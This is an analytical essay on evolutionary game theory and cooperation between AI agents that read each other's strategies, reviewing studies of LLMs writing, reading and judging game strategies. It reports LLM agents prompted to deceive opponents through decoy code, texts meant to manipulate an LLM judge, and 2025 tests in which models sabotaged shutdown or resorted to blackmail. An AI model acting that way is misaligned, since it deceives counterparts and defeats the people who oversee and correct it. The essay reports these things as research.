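Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should cooperate with a copy of itself. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, proposed judging the theories by how well their followers do, and had followers of evidential, causal and functional decision theory compete directly in an evolutionary simulation. A follower of functional decision theory treats its choice as the output of a procedure that gives the same answer wherever it is applied to the same problem, so it expects a copy of itself in the same position to make the same choice.

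Topper argues that functional decision theory performs well in standard game-theory problems and avoids a weakness of evidential decision theory. He imagines a world in which smoking is harmless, but a gene that causes cancer also makes people more likely to smoke. A follower of evidential decision theory would refuse to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the gene. An agent that cooperates because two series of coin tosses matched makes a similar mistake.

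A decision theory tells an agent what to do given what it knows about its partner, but it doesn't provide that knowledge. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a share x of the population cooperates with partners it takes to be its own kind, and everyone else always defects. These cooperators judge their partner's kind correctly with probability r. They earn more than the defectors only if

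x > (1 − r)c / [(2r − 1)(b − c)].

Conditional cooperators spread from any starting share if their recognition is perfect. With b = 3 and c = 1, they need more than about 6 per cent of the population if they are right 90 per cent of the time, and more than 25 per cent if they are right 75 per cent of the time. They cannot spread at all if they are right 60 per cent of the time or less. With b = 2 and c = 1, the two thresholds double to about 12 and 50 per cent, and conditional cooperators must be right more than two thirds of the time to spread.

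Selection can eliminate these agents even when cooperating is good for them. Suppose b = 3, their accuracy is 75 per cent, and they make up 20 per cent of the population. They earn 0.10 each on average, compared with 0 if they all defected. But the defectors earn 0.15, because the cooperators sometimes help them by mistake, so the cooperators' share shrinks.

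## Language models that write and read strategies as code

A proof-searching program such as DupocBot needs a partner whose code is simple enough to prove things about. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which people could submit any program, and each program received its opponent's source code. Analysing that code worked so badly that the top three programs ignored it and acted at random. LLMs can read code that wasn't written for proof search, although they sometimes misread it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests how well LLMs predict a program's behaviour and what code they write when they know an opponent will read it.

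### Predicting behaviour from code

Their first test, SPARC, uses 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public Python library. The programs are 23 to 278 lines long. A model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner determined the correct answers by running the programs.

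A name like "TitForTat" could reveal the answer, so they also made two harder versions. The masked version has no comments or meaningful class names. The obfuscated version also replaces function and variable names with random strings. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions when models reasoned before answering.

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
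| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

Reasoning affected accuracy more than names did. Mistral Small got 40.2 per cent of the original programs right when it had to answer immediately and 79.7 per cent when it could reason first. Models did worse on the 85 strategies that act partly at random. A ten-round run of such a strategy can have either outcome, so even a model that understood the code perfectly might get some of them wrong.

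If conditional cooperators could recognise their own kind with 85 per cent accuracy, they would spread among defectors once they made up about 11 per cent of the population with b = 3 and c = 1, or 21 per cent with b = 2. But the SPARC task is easier than the one such an agent would face. The correct answer is "yes" for both tit for tat and an unconditional cooperator, so a model can score well without telling them apart. The people who wrote these strategies also weren't trying to hide anything.

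### Ten rounds of rewriting

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of Kimi K2 agents write programs to play against each other. Each agent described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python function. The two programs played a ten-round game, the agents saw the payoffs, and both wrote new programs. Each pair did this ten times, and the researchers ran the whole experiment ten times.

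Before writing a program, an agent could read the one its opponent had used in the previous round. The new program also received the opponent's current code while it ran, but it could examine that code only with ordinary tools for searching and parsing text, not with an LLM.

One game was the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid that always contains one red and one blue coin. According to the prompt, a player gains 1 point for collecting either coin and loses 2 when the other player takes the coin of their colour. Leaving the other player's coin alone is therefore much like cooperating in a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, except that the program must also compute where to move.

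The prompts told every agent to maximise its final score, but added different instructions:

- Payoff-maximising agents were to be efficient and to defend their score.
- Cooperative agents were to cooperate wherever possible, avoid deceiving or harming the opponent, and defend themselves if necessary.
- Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent whenever it helped, including through the logic or presentation of their code.

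### Countermeasures, exploitation and feints

GPT-4o compared each new program with the opponent's previous one and classified the tactics. Cooperative agents mostly wrote countermeasures (code that neutralises something in the opponent's program). They also imitated their opponents' logic more than the other agents did, and rarely tried to exploit or mislead anyone. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly used feints (programs designed mainly to mislead). Payoff-maximising agents switched between countermeasures and exploitation.

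All three types of agent did best against cooperative agents, which lost a moderate amount to the other two types. But deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game.

The number of feints is better evidence of what agents intended than of whether they fooled anyone. The prompt invited deception, and GPT-4o could read each agent's description of its strategy, which opponents never saw. An agent that described a trick in that text could be counted as using a feint even if its code was transparent.

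This seems to have happened in an example that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner published in full. In the ninth round of a Coin Game, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent followed a fixed rule for choosing which coin to chase. It planned to predict the opponent's reply to each move it could make and choose the best move. It also planned to hide this calculation behind a decoy function and misleading comments. The program it submitted contains neither, and anyone reading it can see the calculation. The instructions for writing the code had banned comments, which partly explains the failure.

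Errors like this are normal when turning a plan into code. Willis and colleagues, who used the same two steps, kept programs with faulty strategic logic if the programs ran, because they wanted to study what models actually produce. A partner that reads only the description would miss such errors.

### Why the programs stopped reading each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tracked how much each program's behaviour depended on the opponent's current code. In both games, this dependence was highest in the first round of rewriting and then fell sharply. In that round, the agents had no earlier program or results to study, so they could learn about the opponent only by writing a program that inspected the opponent's code during play.

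GPT-4o judged that only 9.9 per cent of programs from the second round on had no link to the opponent's previous program. The agents were still responding to each other, but they did most of the analysis before writing their programs. For instance, the deceptive agent's Coin Game program contains a copy of the opponent's old rule and never checks the current code, so it would have made wrong predictions if the opponent had changed that rule.

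Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program, and Halstead effort estimates how hard its code is to understand. In the prisoner's dilemma, both measures fell steadily as agents stopped parsing code and settled on variants of tit for tat. This is reasonable in a ten-round match, because a program can retaliate in the round after a defection without having predicted it.

In the Coin Game, both measures rose until the final round, when they declined slightly. To reciprocate in this game, a program has to track positions on a grid whose edges wrap around, estimate which player will reach each coin first, and adjust when a new coin appears, so repeating the opponent's last move isn't enough. Agents found more of these details to handle as they rewrote their programs.

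Even in the prisoner's dilemma, simple reciprocity has a weakness that reading code could fix. The agents knew that each match would last ten rounds. Two programs playing tit for tat earn 30 points each, but a program that plays tit for tat for nine rounds and then defects earns 32 against tit for tat, because its partner has no later round in which to retaliate. The partner could foresee the defection only by reading the program's code, unless the program had done the same thing in an earlier match.

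The decline in code-reading is also weak evidence about strangers, because they have no earlier matches to learn from. Their situation is closest to the first round of rewriting, when programs relied on each other's code the most. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not compare these games with a version with hidden code, so it is unclear how much reading the code contributed to cooperation.

In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without requiring an exact match. Ten pairs of independently written programs each played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 out of 306 times. But the prompt also suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat if the code analysis was inconclusive, which alone could produce these figures.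 The programs also never played against a defector disguised as one of them.

### Which objective gains share

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured the average payoffs between cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising agents, then applied replicator dynamics to see which objectives would survive selection. In the Coin Game, only payoff-maximising agents remained, whatever the starting mix.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents. Cooperative agents can therefore resist deceptive ones if they start out common enough, but they cannot take over from every starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents do better in this game than in the Coin Game because tit for tat is effective and easy to write, whereas a Coin Game program also needs to reason about space and time.

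A stable population of deceptive agents may still cooperate, because selection acted on the prompts, and agents told that they may deceive can still write tit for tat if it earns more. The calculation also used one model and three fixed prompts. Its prisoner's dilemma matches lasted 50 rounds, so it shows how these objectives compete when partners, unlike strangers, have plenty of time to retaliate.

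### Later work and newer models

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) independently developed a similar idea in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. In their method, an LLM reads the other player's code and writes the best reply it can, then revises it using the payoffs and automatic tests of whether the code works. The method succeeded in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where players have little reason to exploit each other. In a donation game, by contrast, the best reply to CooperateBot is to defect, so better code-reading helps cooperation only if the programs being read are themselves conditional.

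Models released since then can read strategies very accurately under favourable conditions. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), readers received plain-language descriptions of 100 game-playing programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and correctly predicted the programs' moves in all 755 situations sampled. LLMs also played against programs whose code and description they could see. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible play and 1 is the best reply, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.98 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.97 in five games with known solutions. The older Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 whether or not it could see the program. Success meant winning chips from a fixed opponent, which is closer to exploitation than cooperation.

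Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner left open whether anyone could formally verify programs written by LLMs. Duclaux and colleagues have made some progress on this question. They used an agent built on Claude models to help prove how each pair of their eight programs would act, and checked the proofs with Lean. However, those programs are short, and researchers chose them in advance. None of this later work uses 2026 models to repeat the competition between cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising agents.

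### Strategies written in plain language

If an LLM reads the strategies, they don't have to be code. In the Open Strategy Dictator Game, announced in November 2025, participants submit their strategies as a few paragraphs of ordinary text. One player, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum with a recipient who has no say. An LLM judge applies the dictator's text to the recipient's text to decide what the dictator would do.

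The first results came from a toy tournament with 60 units at stake in each encounter. In Round 4, "anti-exploiter", a strategy that rewards players that aim to cooperate, kept all 60 units when it met "tiger", which always takes everything. In Round 10, "friend-to-all", which always divides the money equally, split it with anti-exploiter.

Glass later analysed a version with nine strategies, about 500 words in total. The dictator either shares the 60 units equally or takes them all, and each extra unit is worth less to a player than the one before. On this scale, sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, so the game resembles a donation game in which b is about five times c. If every unit were worth the same, the dictator would lose as much as the recipient gained, and cooperation would produce no net gain.

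Each strategy met all nine, including itself, in both roles. The table shows the three highest and two lowest total scores.

| Strategy | Shares with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Those that would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators that are not "overly generous" | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Those that would share with an unconditional cooperator | 57.7 |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.1 |
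| Selfish | Nobody | 40.4 |

Cooperation coalition takes from unconditional cooperators, as PrudentBot does, while Chivalry punishes strategies that exploit them. The two therefore take from each other, although both are meant to reward cooperation. Under strong simulated selection, about 80 per cent of starting mixes led to a population with Cooperation coalition and almost no unconditional cooperators. In the rest, Chivalry survived and protected the unconditional cooperators. In both cases, nearly every encounter ended in sharing.

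The judge was Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision in 79 of the 81 pairings and Claude Fable 5 in 78, so the results depend little on which of these models is the judge. But they do depend on the judge's inclinations. When two Mirrors meet, their texts allow either mutual sharing or mutual taking, and the judge chose sharing, partly because it considered Mirror cooperative in nature. FairBot's code has the same circular problem, but Löb's theorem resolves it.

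An experiment this small can show that LLMs can apply short conditional rules consistently, but not which strategy would win in an open population. Mirror's lead over the coalition was only 0.05, and one extra entrant could reverse it. Glass points out that for any strategy, someone could write another that recognises it and singles it out. When he varied the payoffs, conditional cooperators prevailed whenever sharing produced a net gain, but he reused the same nine texts and decisions.

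The judge also carried out each published strategy faithfully, so no player could publish one rule and follow another. An early reader of the announcement expected the best entries to be texts that manipulated the judge, regardless of the opponent's strategy. The organisers responded by reviewing entries by hand and rejecting obvious attempts. In an open market, each agent would need its own defence against such texts whenever it read a stranger's strategy.

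## Whether selection favours strategies that are cheap to read

Short, plain strategies save everyone effort when agents read each other's strategies before interacting, but selection won't necessarily produce them. Economists have studied a related pressure since the 1980s, using models that penalise strategies for being complicated to run.

### Machines that pay for every state

In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) modelled two players who each choose a machine to play an endlessly repeated game for them. Each machine is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move and, together with its partner's move, its next state. A machine that always cooperates needs one state. Tit for tat and grim trigger each need two, one for cooperating and one for defecting. A machine that punishes a defection for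 exactly three rounds needs at least four.

Each round, a player pays a small fee for every state in its machine, whether or not the machine uses it. Rubinstein made the fee so small that it matters only when two machines earn the same average payoff. His payoffs are those of a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Even this tiny fee undermines grim trigger:

1. Two players use grim trigger. Both machines cooperate for ever and earn 2 per round, so neither enters its defecting state.
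2. One player deletes that state. Its machine now always cooperates, still earns 2 and costs less to keep.
3. The other player's best reply is now a one-state machine that always defects and earns 3 per round.

Tit for tat fails for the same reason. Rubinstein compares the deleted state to institutions and human abilities that decay when people don't use them regularly.

A threat can survive if the machine also uses its punishing states in normal play. Rubinstein required that neither player would want to change machines at any point in the game. Under that condition, players either always defect or take turns exploiting each other. Taking turns gives the two players a combined average of 2 per round, compared with 4 for full cooperation.

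*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) studied ordinary Nash equilibria, in which players compare machines only at the start. This allows more cooperation. Tat for tit is one machine that benefits. It defects until its partner also defects, then cooperates until its partner defects again. Two copies defect in the first round and cooperate from then on. Each needs its defecting state for that first round, so neither player can delete it in advance. A machine that always defects against tat for tit earns 3 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 1.5, while a copy earns 2. With b = 2 and c = 1, both would average 1, and always defecting would win because it needs fewer states.

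### Which machines survive selection

Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, asked which machines could persist in an evolving population. Their test compares the machines' payoffs, including those against rare newcomers, and compares their number of states only if the payoffs tie. A population of tat for tit passes. In general, only populations that earn the highest possible total payoff can pass, so in a prisoner's dilemma the machines must cooperate after an opening phase.

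Volij's *In defense of DEFECT* (2001) objected that the standard definition of evolutionary stability considers the number of states before payoffs against rare newcomers. Under that definition, only the one-state machine that always defects is stable. Any cooperative machine that is in equilibrium with itself has a look-alike with the same number of states that makes the same moves but ignores its partner's. The look-alike earns as much as the original, so it can become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit it.

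Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, calls such look-alikes "toothless". He applied replicator dynamics to randomly matched machines with a fixed payoff penalty per state. Universal defection was again the most secure outcome, but its resistance to grim trigger vanished as matches became longer and the penalty shrank.

Tat for tit could also resist small invasions if the population already contained machines that exploit look-alikes that cannot punish. In Schlag's example, with payoffs of 5, 3, 0 and −1, such a machine earns 5 in almost every round against a look-alike, which loses 1 each time. Against a real tat for tit, it soon settles into mutual cooperation. The exploiters therefore remove machines that cannot punish, much as PrudentBots limit the number of CooperateBots in Garrabrant's mix.

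*In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and Garcia, 2012) reports simulations of a game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, equivalent to a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Cooperation fell as the cost per state rose from zero to 0.1, at which point it almost disappeared even when matches never ended. Very small costs had little effect, but a given cost reduced cooperation more in larger populations, where chance is less likely to outweigh a small difference in payoffs.

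The effect of a complexity penalty also depends on what is penalised. In the simulations in Ho's *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information* (1996), cooperation broke down when machines were penalised for their size, but not when they were penalised for switching states. This is probably because two cooperating machines rarely switch, so they incur no penalty for keeping an unused punishing state. Van Veelen and Garcia caution that Ho's runs of 100 generations may have been too short to support strong conclusions.

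AI agents could face either kind of cost. An instruction to retaliate that sits in an LLM's prompt uses computation every time the model runs, like Rubinstein's fee. A separate retaliation routine that runs only after a defection uses almost no computation until then.

Occasional mistakes can also protect punishment, because machines then have to use their punishing states. Volij cites a 1990 result by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin in which full cooperation became the only evolutionarily stable outcome once players allowed for mistakes. In all these models, partners stay together for many rounds. Among strangers, the same pressure would act on any rule for checking a partner's record or code, since the rule seems unnecessary while everyone cooperates.

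### Did clarity help tit for tat?

The best-known argument for simple strategies comes from Axelrod's two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Tit for tat was the simplest of the 14 programs submitted to the first tournament, and it won. It also won the second, which had 62 entries, some of them very elaborate. Axelrod attributed its success partly to its clarity, which, he wrote, "makes it intelligible to the other player" and so encourages lasting cooperation.

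In a review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore disputed both tit for tat's success and Axelrod's explanation for it. When Bruce Linster reran Axelrod's evolutionary simulation, tit for tat ended with only a little over a sixth of the population, and it was the most common survivor from only about a quarter of possible starting mixes. Binmore also argued that cooperation can evolve without clarity, as long as a new strategy can recognise copies of itself.

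Linster also started with all 26 machines that have at most two states, and grim trigger usually ended up as more than half of the population. This counts against Axelrod's claim that forgiveness helps, but it is little evidence about clarity, because grim trigger is as simple as tit for tat.

A larger tournament offers a better test of whether simple strategies have an advantage. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used evolutionary and similar search methods to train strategies against more than 170 opponents. They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds per match and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The 11 strategies with the highest typical scores were all trained, and tit for tat never won.

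| Trained strategy | How it chooses a move | Average score per round |
|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | Table with 64 entries, based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two | 2.955 |
| Evolved FSM 16 | Automaton with 16 states | 2.952 |
| Evolved FSM 4 | Automaton with four states | 2.910 |
| PSO Gambler Mem1 | Four probabilities, based on the previous round | 2.901 |

A strategy doesn't have to be simple to win, though the extra complexity raised scores by only about 2 per cent. The trained strategies also had an advantage because they faced many of the opponents they had trained against. Training did not penalise extra states, and two of the 16 states in the larger automaton did nothing.

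The leading strategies never defected first, and they retaliated quickly when an opponent did. Opponents therefore didn't need to understand all 64 entries in a table to learn that cooperation would benefit them.

These results do not show whether readable code helps, because Harper and colleagues' rules prevented players from inspecting each other. An opponent could learn about a strategy only from its moves. Axelrod's explanation also requires opponents that try to infer their partner's strategy and adjust to it. One strategy that does this, Desired Belief Strategy, came twelfth in the standard tournament. It came first when 5 per cent of moves went wrong, but took six times as long to run as a trained 16-state automaton.

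### Readability mainly benefits the reader

Pressure to use fewer resources can make strategies easier to understand. Van Veelen and Garcia point out that in an endless game, a partner can work out the whole rule of a machine with no unused states and then choose the best reply. A partner can't safely test a machine that might respond to one defection by defecting for ever. Removing unused states removes the parts of a strategy that its ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal.

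But an agent meeting a stranger has no time to learn this way, so it must read the stranger's code or a description of it. Partners do that work, so an owner who makes its agent easier to read gains no selective advantage unless partners treat the agent better in return.

In a hypothetical example, strangers play a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Some agents are conditional cooperators, which read their partner's program and cooperate if it would cooperate with them. An owner can make its agent easy to read, but the simpler program works less well, which lowers the payoff by g = 0.1 per encounter.

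Suppose first that conditional cooperators read every partner, however much effort it takes. Readable and hard-to-read cooperators then receive the same help, but the readable ones earn 0.1 less, so selection slowly removes them. Their share of the cooperators takes about 92 units of time to fall from 99 to 1 per cent, ten times as long as unconditional cooperators took to disappear in the first section.

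This leaves everyone worse off. If reading an easy program lowers an agent's payoff by 0.05 and reading a hard one lowers it by 0.5, agents in a fully readable population earn 2 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 1.85 each, compared with 1.5 in a population of hard-to-read cooperators. Making an agent readable is like cooperating in another donation game, where the owner gives up 0.1 to save its partner 0.45.

Suppose conditional cooperators limit how much they read and defect against any program that exceeds the limit. DupocBot's limit on proof length works this way. If a share x of the population consists of readable conditional cooperators, each earns 2x − 0.1 before any deduction for reading, and all other agents earn nothing. The readable agents therefore spread once x exceeds g/(b − c), which is 5 per cent. Deducting 0.05 per encounter for reading raises the threshold to 7.5 per cent.

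The rule of refusing hard-to-read programs is difficult to maintain, because an agent with a larger budget can gain by breaking it. The agent earns nothing if it refuses such a program. If it reads the program and finds a conditional cooperator, it earns b − c = 2 minus the reading cost, so it profits whenever that cost is below 2. But it doesn't know in advance whether the program is a conditional cooperator. At a reading cost of 0.5, reading is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of hard-to-read programs are.

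Larger budgets can also spread by chance when almost every program is easy to read, because an agent then rarely has to refuse anyone and the rule, like grim trigger's defecting state, is seldom used. In a population made up almost entirely of conditional cooperators, owners do better with hard-to-read programs once more than 95 per cent of partners are willing to read them.

The budget rule therefore works best where hard-to-read programs are mostly defectors or take enormous resources to read. As AI models get better at reading code and need fewer resources to do it, fewer honest programs will take too many resources to read, and owners will have less reason to simplify theirs.

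### Exploitation and disguise

Exploiters can also look for weaknesses in a program they can read. Suppose 10 per cent of the population can find a flaw in readable cooperators and get help without giving any. Each readable agent then loses another 0.1 on average, and the 5 per cent threshold in the example doubles to 10 per cent. This is a realistic danger for published strategies, since the best language model in *GENSTRAT* played almost perfectly against programs it could read.

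Exploitation doesn't always harm cooperation. Schlag's look-alikes don't punish defectors, but they behave exactly like tat for tit until someone defects. Exploiters who could read the code would find them at once, which would give owners a reason to keep their agents' ability to punish. Readability is most dangerous for a program that is meant to punish defectors but contains a mistake.

Readable code can also mislead if it doesn't control the agent, as with Duclaux and colleagues' undetectable deviations. If a partner rewards readability without checking what actually runs, defectors have a reason to write clear code too. In the example, a defector could give up the same 0.1 to look readable and get 3 from each cooperator it deceived, compared with 2 for an honest agent.

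### Would an agent rewrite itself to be easier to read?

An agent that can change its own code might make itself easier to inspect so that others trust it. In the example, a readable conditional cooperator gains b − c = 2 when it meets a partner with a reading budget, so rewriting is worthwhile if the agent expects more than 5 per cent of its encounters to be with such partners.

Even this threshold could disappear if the agent can recognise these partners in advance and simplify its code only for them. It then loses 0.1 only when it expects to gain 2, so it can benefit even if such partners are very rare, whereas an agent that is always readable loses 0.1 in every encounter.

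One objection is that giving up complicated methods to win a partner's trust may make an agent less useful to its owner. The agent also has to know how its partner will read its code, because rewriting it to suit one partner's proof search could make it harder for another partner's language model to read.

The agent could avoid much of this problem by leaving most of its code unchanged and adding a small, readable routine that decides only whether to cooperate. Like a contract, the routine could apply to a single encounter and include conditions for ending it early. The agent could still use complicated methods for the work itself, and would commit only to the behaviour its partner cares about.

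This reduces what the partner has to read, but the partner must still check that the routine controls the agent's decision, because the rest of the code could override it. Any mistake in the routine would also bind the agent, and partners could study it before they act. A smaller step would be for an agent to avoid making its code deliberately obscure, which takes little effort but may still leave the code too complicated for a partner to verify.

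Language models have shown little sign so far of simplifying their strategies for this reason, either in *CoopEval* or in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's code-writing games. Neither study made cooperation depend on strategies being easy to read, so neither shows what the models would do if partners refused to deal with programs they couldn't understand.

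## Agents that can change each other's goals, learning or payoffs

In the models so far, an agent's goals and possible payoffs stay fixed while it deals with a partner. Some agents may be able to influence a partner's goals, its payoffs, or what it learns from an encounter. Even an agent that can change only its own goals can affect how others treat it, if they can see those goals.

### Goals that partners can see

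Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) modelled randomly matched agents who choose whatever action best serves their goals. These goals may differ from material payoffs, and could include fairness or revenge. Selection depends only on material payoffs, such as b and c in the donation game. Each agent sees its partner's goals with probability p.

Suppose nearly everyone in a donation game is selfish and defects. A few newcomers want to do the same as their partner, and like mutual cooperation best. If agents always see their partner's goals (p = 1), the newcomers defect against selfish agents and cooperate with each other. They earn more on average than the selfish agents, so their share grows. They resemble Robson's secret handshake, but a mimic cannot exploit them because they see their partner's goals and not just a signal. Dekel et al. showed that with full observation, only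 efficient outcomes can be stable, which in a donation game means mutual cooperation.

If p is 0, no agent can treat another differently because of its goals. An agent that wants to cooperate loses c and gets nothing in return. Stable outcomes must therefore be Nash equilibria of the material game, and the only one is mutual defection.

According to *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019), a prisoner's dilemma has no stable outcome between these extremes. Defection is unstable because even a small chance of recognition helps newcomers that cooperate only when they recognise each other. With p = 0.1, b = 3 and c = 1, two such newcomers earn 0.2 each on average, while defectors earn 0.

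Cooperation is unstable whether or not agents tolerate a small risk of defection. If they do, a newcomer can defect just rarely enough that they keep cooperating with it. If they tolerate no risk, then once a single defector arrives, they defect against every partner whose goals they cannot see.

### Disguised goals

In Heller and Mohlin's main model, some agents can hide their goals. Each agent has a level of sophistication, and higher levels reduce its payoff more. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one may deceive the other. The deceiver then sees its partner's goals and can make the partner believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If there is no deception, the agents see each other's goals.

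Suppose everyone cooperates and has the lowest level of sophistication. An agent that successfully deceives its partner gains c, because it receives help without giving any. If it succeeds with probability q and its greater sophistication lowers its payoff by k per encounter, deception is profitable when qc exceeds k. Cooperation is therefore stable only if c is at most k/q, which Heller and Mohlin call the effective cost of deception. If several higher levels are available, this condition must hold for the one with the lowest k/q.

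Suppose c = 1 and an agent can deceive half of its partners. If the sophistication this requires lowers its payoff by 0.6, the effective cost is 1.2 and cooperation is stable. If it lowers the payoff by only 0.4, the effective cost is 0.8, deceivers spread, and no stable outcome exists. Heller and Mohlin suspect that such populations cycle between naive cooperation and a mixture of naive and sophisticated agents, but leave this for future work.

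In this model, deception can make an agent help only if the agent's goals sometimes favour cooperation, because a deceived agent still acts on its own goals. A selfish agent defects in a donation game whatever it believes about its partner.

In a version of the model where agents' goals can also depend on what kind of partner they face, a whole population can stay sophisticated to protect itself from deception. In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, mutual cooperation can then be stable if staying sophisticated lowers each agent's payoff by less than 2, the full payoff from mutual cooperation. Many other outcomes also become stable, much as in program games.

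The cooperative result is fragile because it assumes that agents see their partner's goals perfectly, without losing any payoff, unless someone deceives them. If agents sometimes can't see those goals at all, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is unstable even when deception would reduce the deceiver's payoff too much to be worthwhile. For AI agents, seeing a partner's goals might mean reading its instructions or the reward function used to train it, but neither fully determines what a trained model will do.

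### Goals that an owner chooses

An AI agent's goals can come from selection, but its owner can also choose them to influence other agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) starts from Thomas Schelling's observation that people can gain by sending someone else to bargain for them. The best negotiator is often less eager to reach agreement than the person they represent. An owner may be able to choose an AI agent's preferences almost freely, whereas a human negotiator's are hard to change.

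Hadfield and Koh suggest studying a "preference selection game", in which owners first choose their agents' goals and the agents then bargain over a surplus. They warn that a race to the bottom among owners could destroy the surplus, but they do not work out an example.

In a hypothetical bargain over 10 units, each owner chooses either a flexible agent or a tough one that refuses any share below 7. Two flexible agents get 5 each. When a tough agent meets a flexible one, the tough agent gets 7 and the flexible one accepts 3. Two tough agents cannot agree, so both get nothing.

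If a share t of the population is tough, a tough agent earns 7(1 − t) on average and a flexible agent earns 5(1 − t) + 3t. These are equal when t is 40 per cent. Under replicator dynamics, the population settles there, because tough agents earn more than flexible agents when t is lower and less when it is higher. At that point, two tough agents meet in 16 per cent of encounters and lose the whole surplus. Both types average 4.2 units, compared with 5 if all agents were flexible.

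Letting agents see each other's goals doesn't solve this problem if their owners choose those goals in advance. A tough agent might do better if it could soften its demands when it met another tough agent, but an opponent that expected this would have less reason to take those demands seriously.

Hadfield and Koh also ask what happens when goals change during play. An agent might adopt different goals for the next period because its later actions would then serve its present goals better. For example, an agent that wants the largest share of a surplus could make itself indifferent to failure before it bargains. Changing its goals goes further than rewriting its code to be easier to read, because the new goals change what the agent will do.

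Owners might also reprogram their agents during a game, and Hadfield and Koh ask whether the agents would allow it. They cite 2025 safety tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Those tests concerned agents and the people controlling them, so they provide little evidence of how an agent would respond to a stranger's attempt to change its goals.

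Observing an agent's goals is also less useful when those goals can change. A partner may correctly see that an agent wants to cooperate, but the agent or its owner may change that goal before the agent acts. If this happens often enough, it has the same effect as hiding the goals from the start. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether economists need new equilibrium concepts for such agents.

### Controlling what a partner can earn

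An agent that cannot change its partner's goals may still be able to change which behaviour benefits the partner. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered zero-determinant strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player using one can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does.

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, for example, let x be the share of rounds in which an agent cooperates and y the share in which its partner does.

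1. Over a long match, the agent earns 3y − x per round and its partner earns 3x − y.
2. Suppose the agent wants to earn exactly twice as much as its partner. It needs 3y − x = 2(3x − y), which simplifies to x = 5y/7.
3. The agent can achieve this by cooperating with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates and always defecting after its partner defects.
4. The partner then earns 8y/7, so its best choice is to cooperate every time. It earns about 1.14 per round and the agent earns about 2.29.

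Tit for tat is also a zero-determinant strategy. It makes x equal to y, so both players earn 2y and the partner again does best by always cooperating.

McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, extended this idea to games whose payoffs change from round to round. They also developed an algorithm, called an enforcer, that learns such strategies from experience. It is designed to maintain a chosen relationship between the two agents' payoffs, usually equality, rather than maximise its own.

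In one test, the enforcer played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 against 100 randomly generated opponents, one after another. Each match lasted 100 rounds on average. By the end, the enforcer had learned a strategy much like tit for tat, which gave it almost the same payoff as any opponent it played. An opponent could therefore raise its own payoff only by raising the enforcer's too.

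Enforcing equal payoffs can also steer a partner towards the amount of cooperation that is best for both players. In another game, players could defect, give a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1, or give a benefit of 4 at a cost of 2.5. Each player earns 2 if both give the smaller benefit, but only 1.5 if both give the larger one. The enforcer's strategy made mutual giving of the smaller benefit the best outcome for a self-interested partner.

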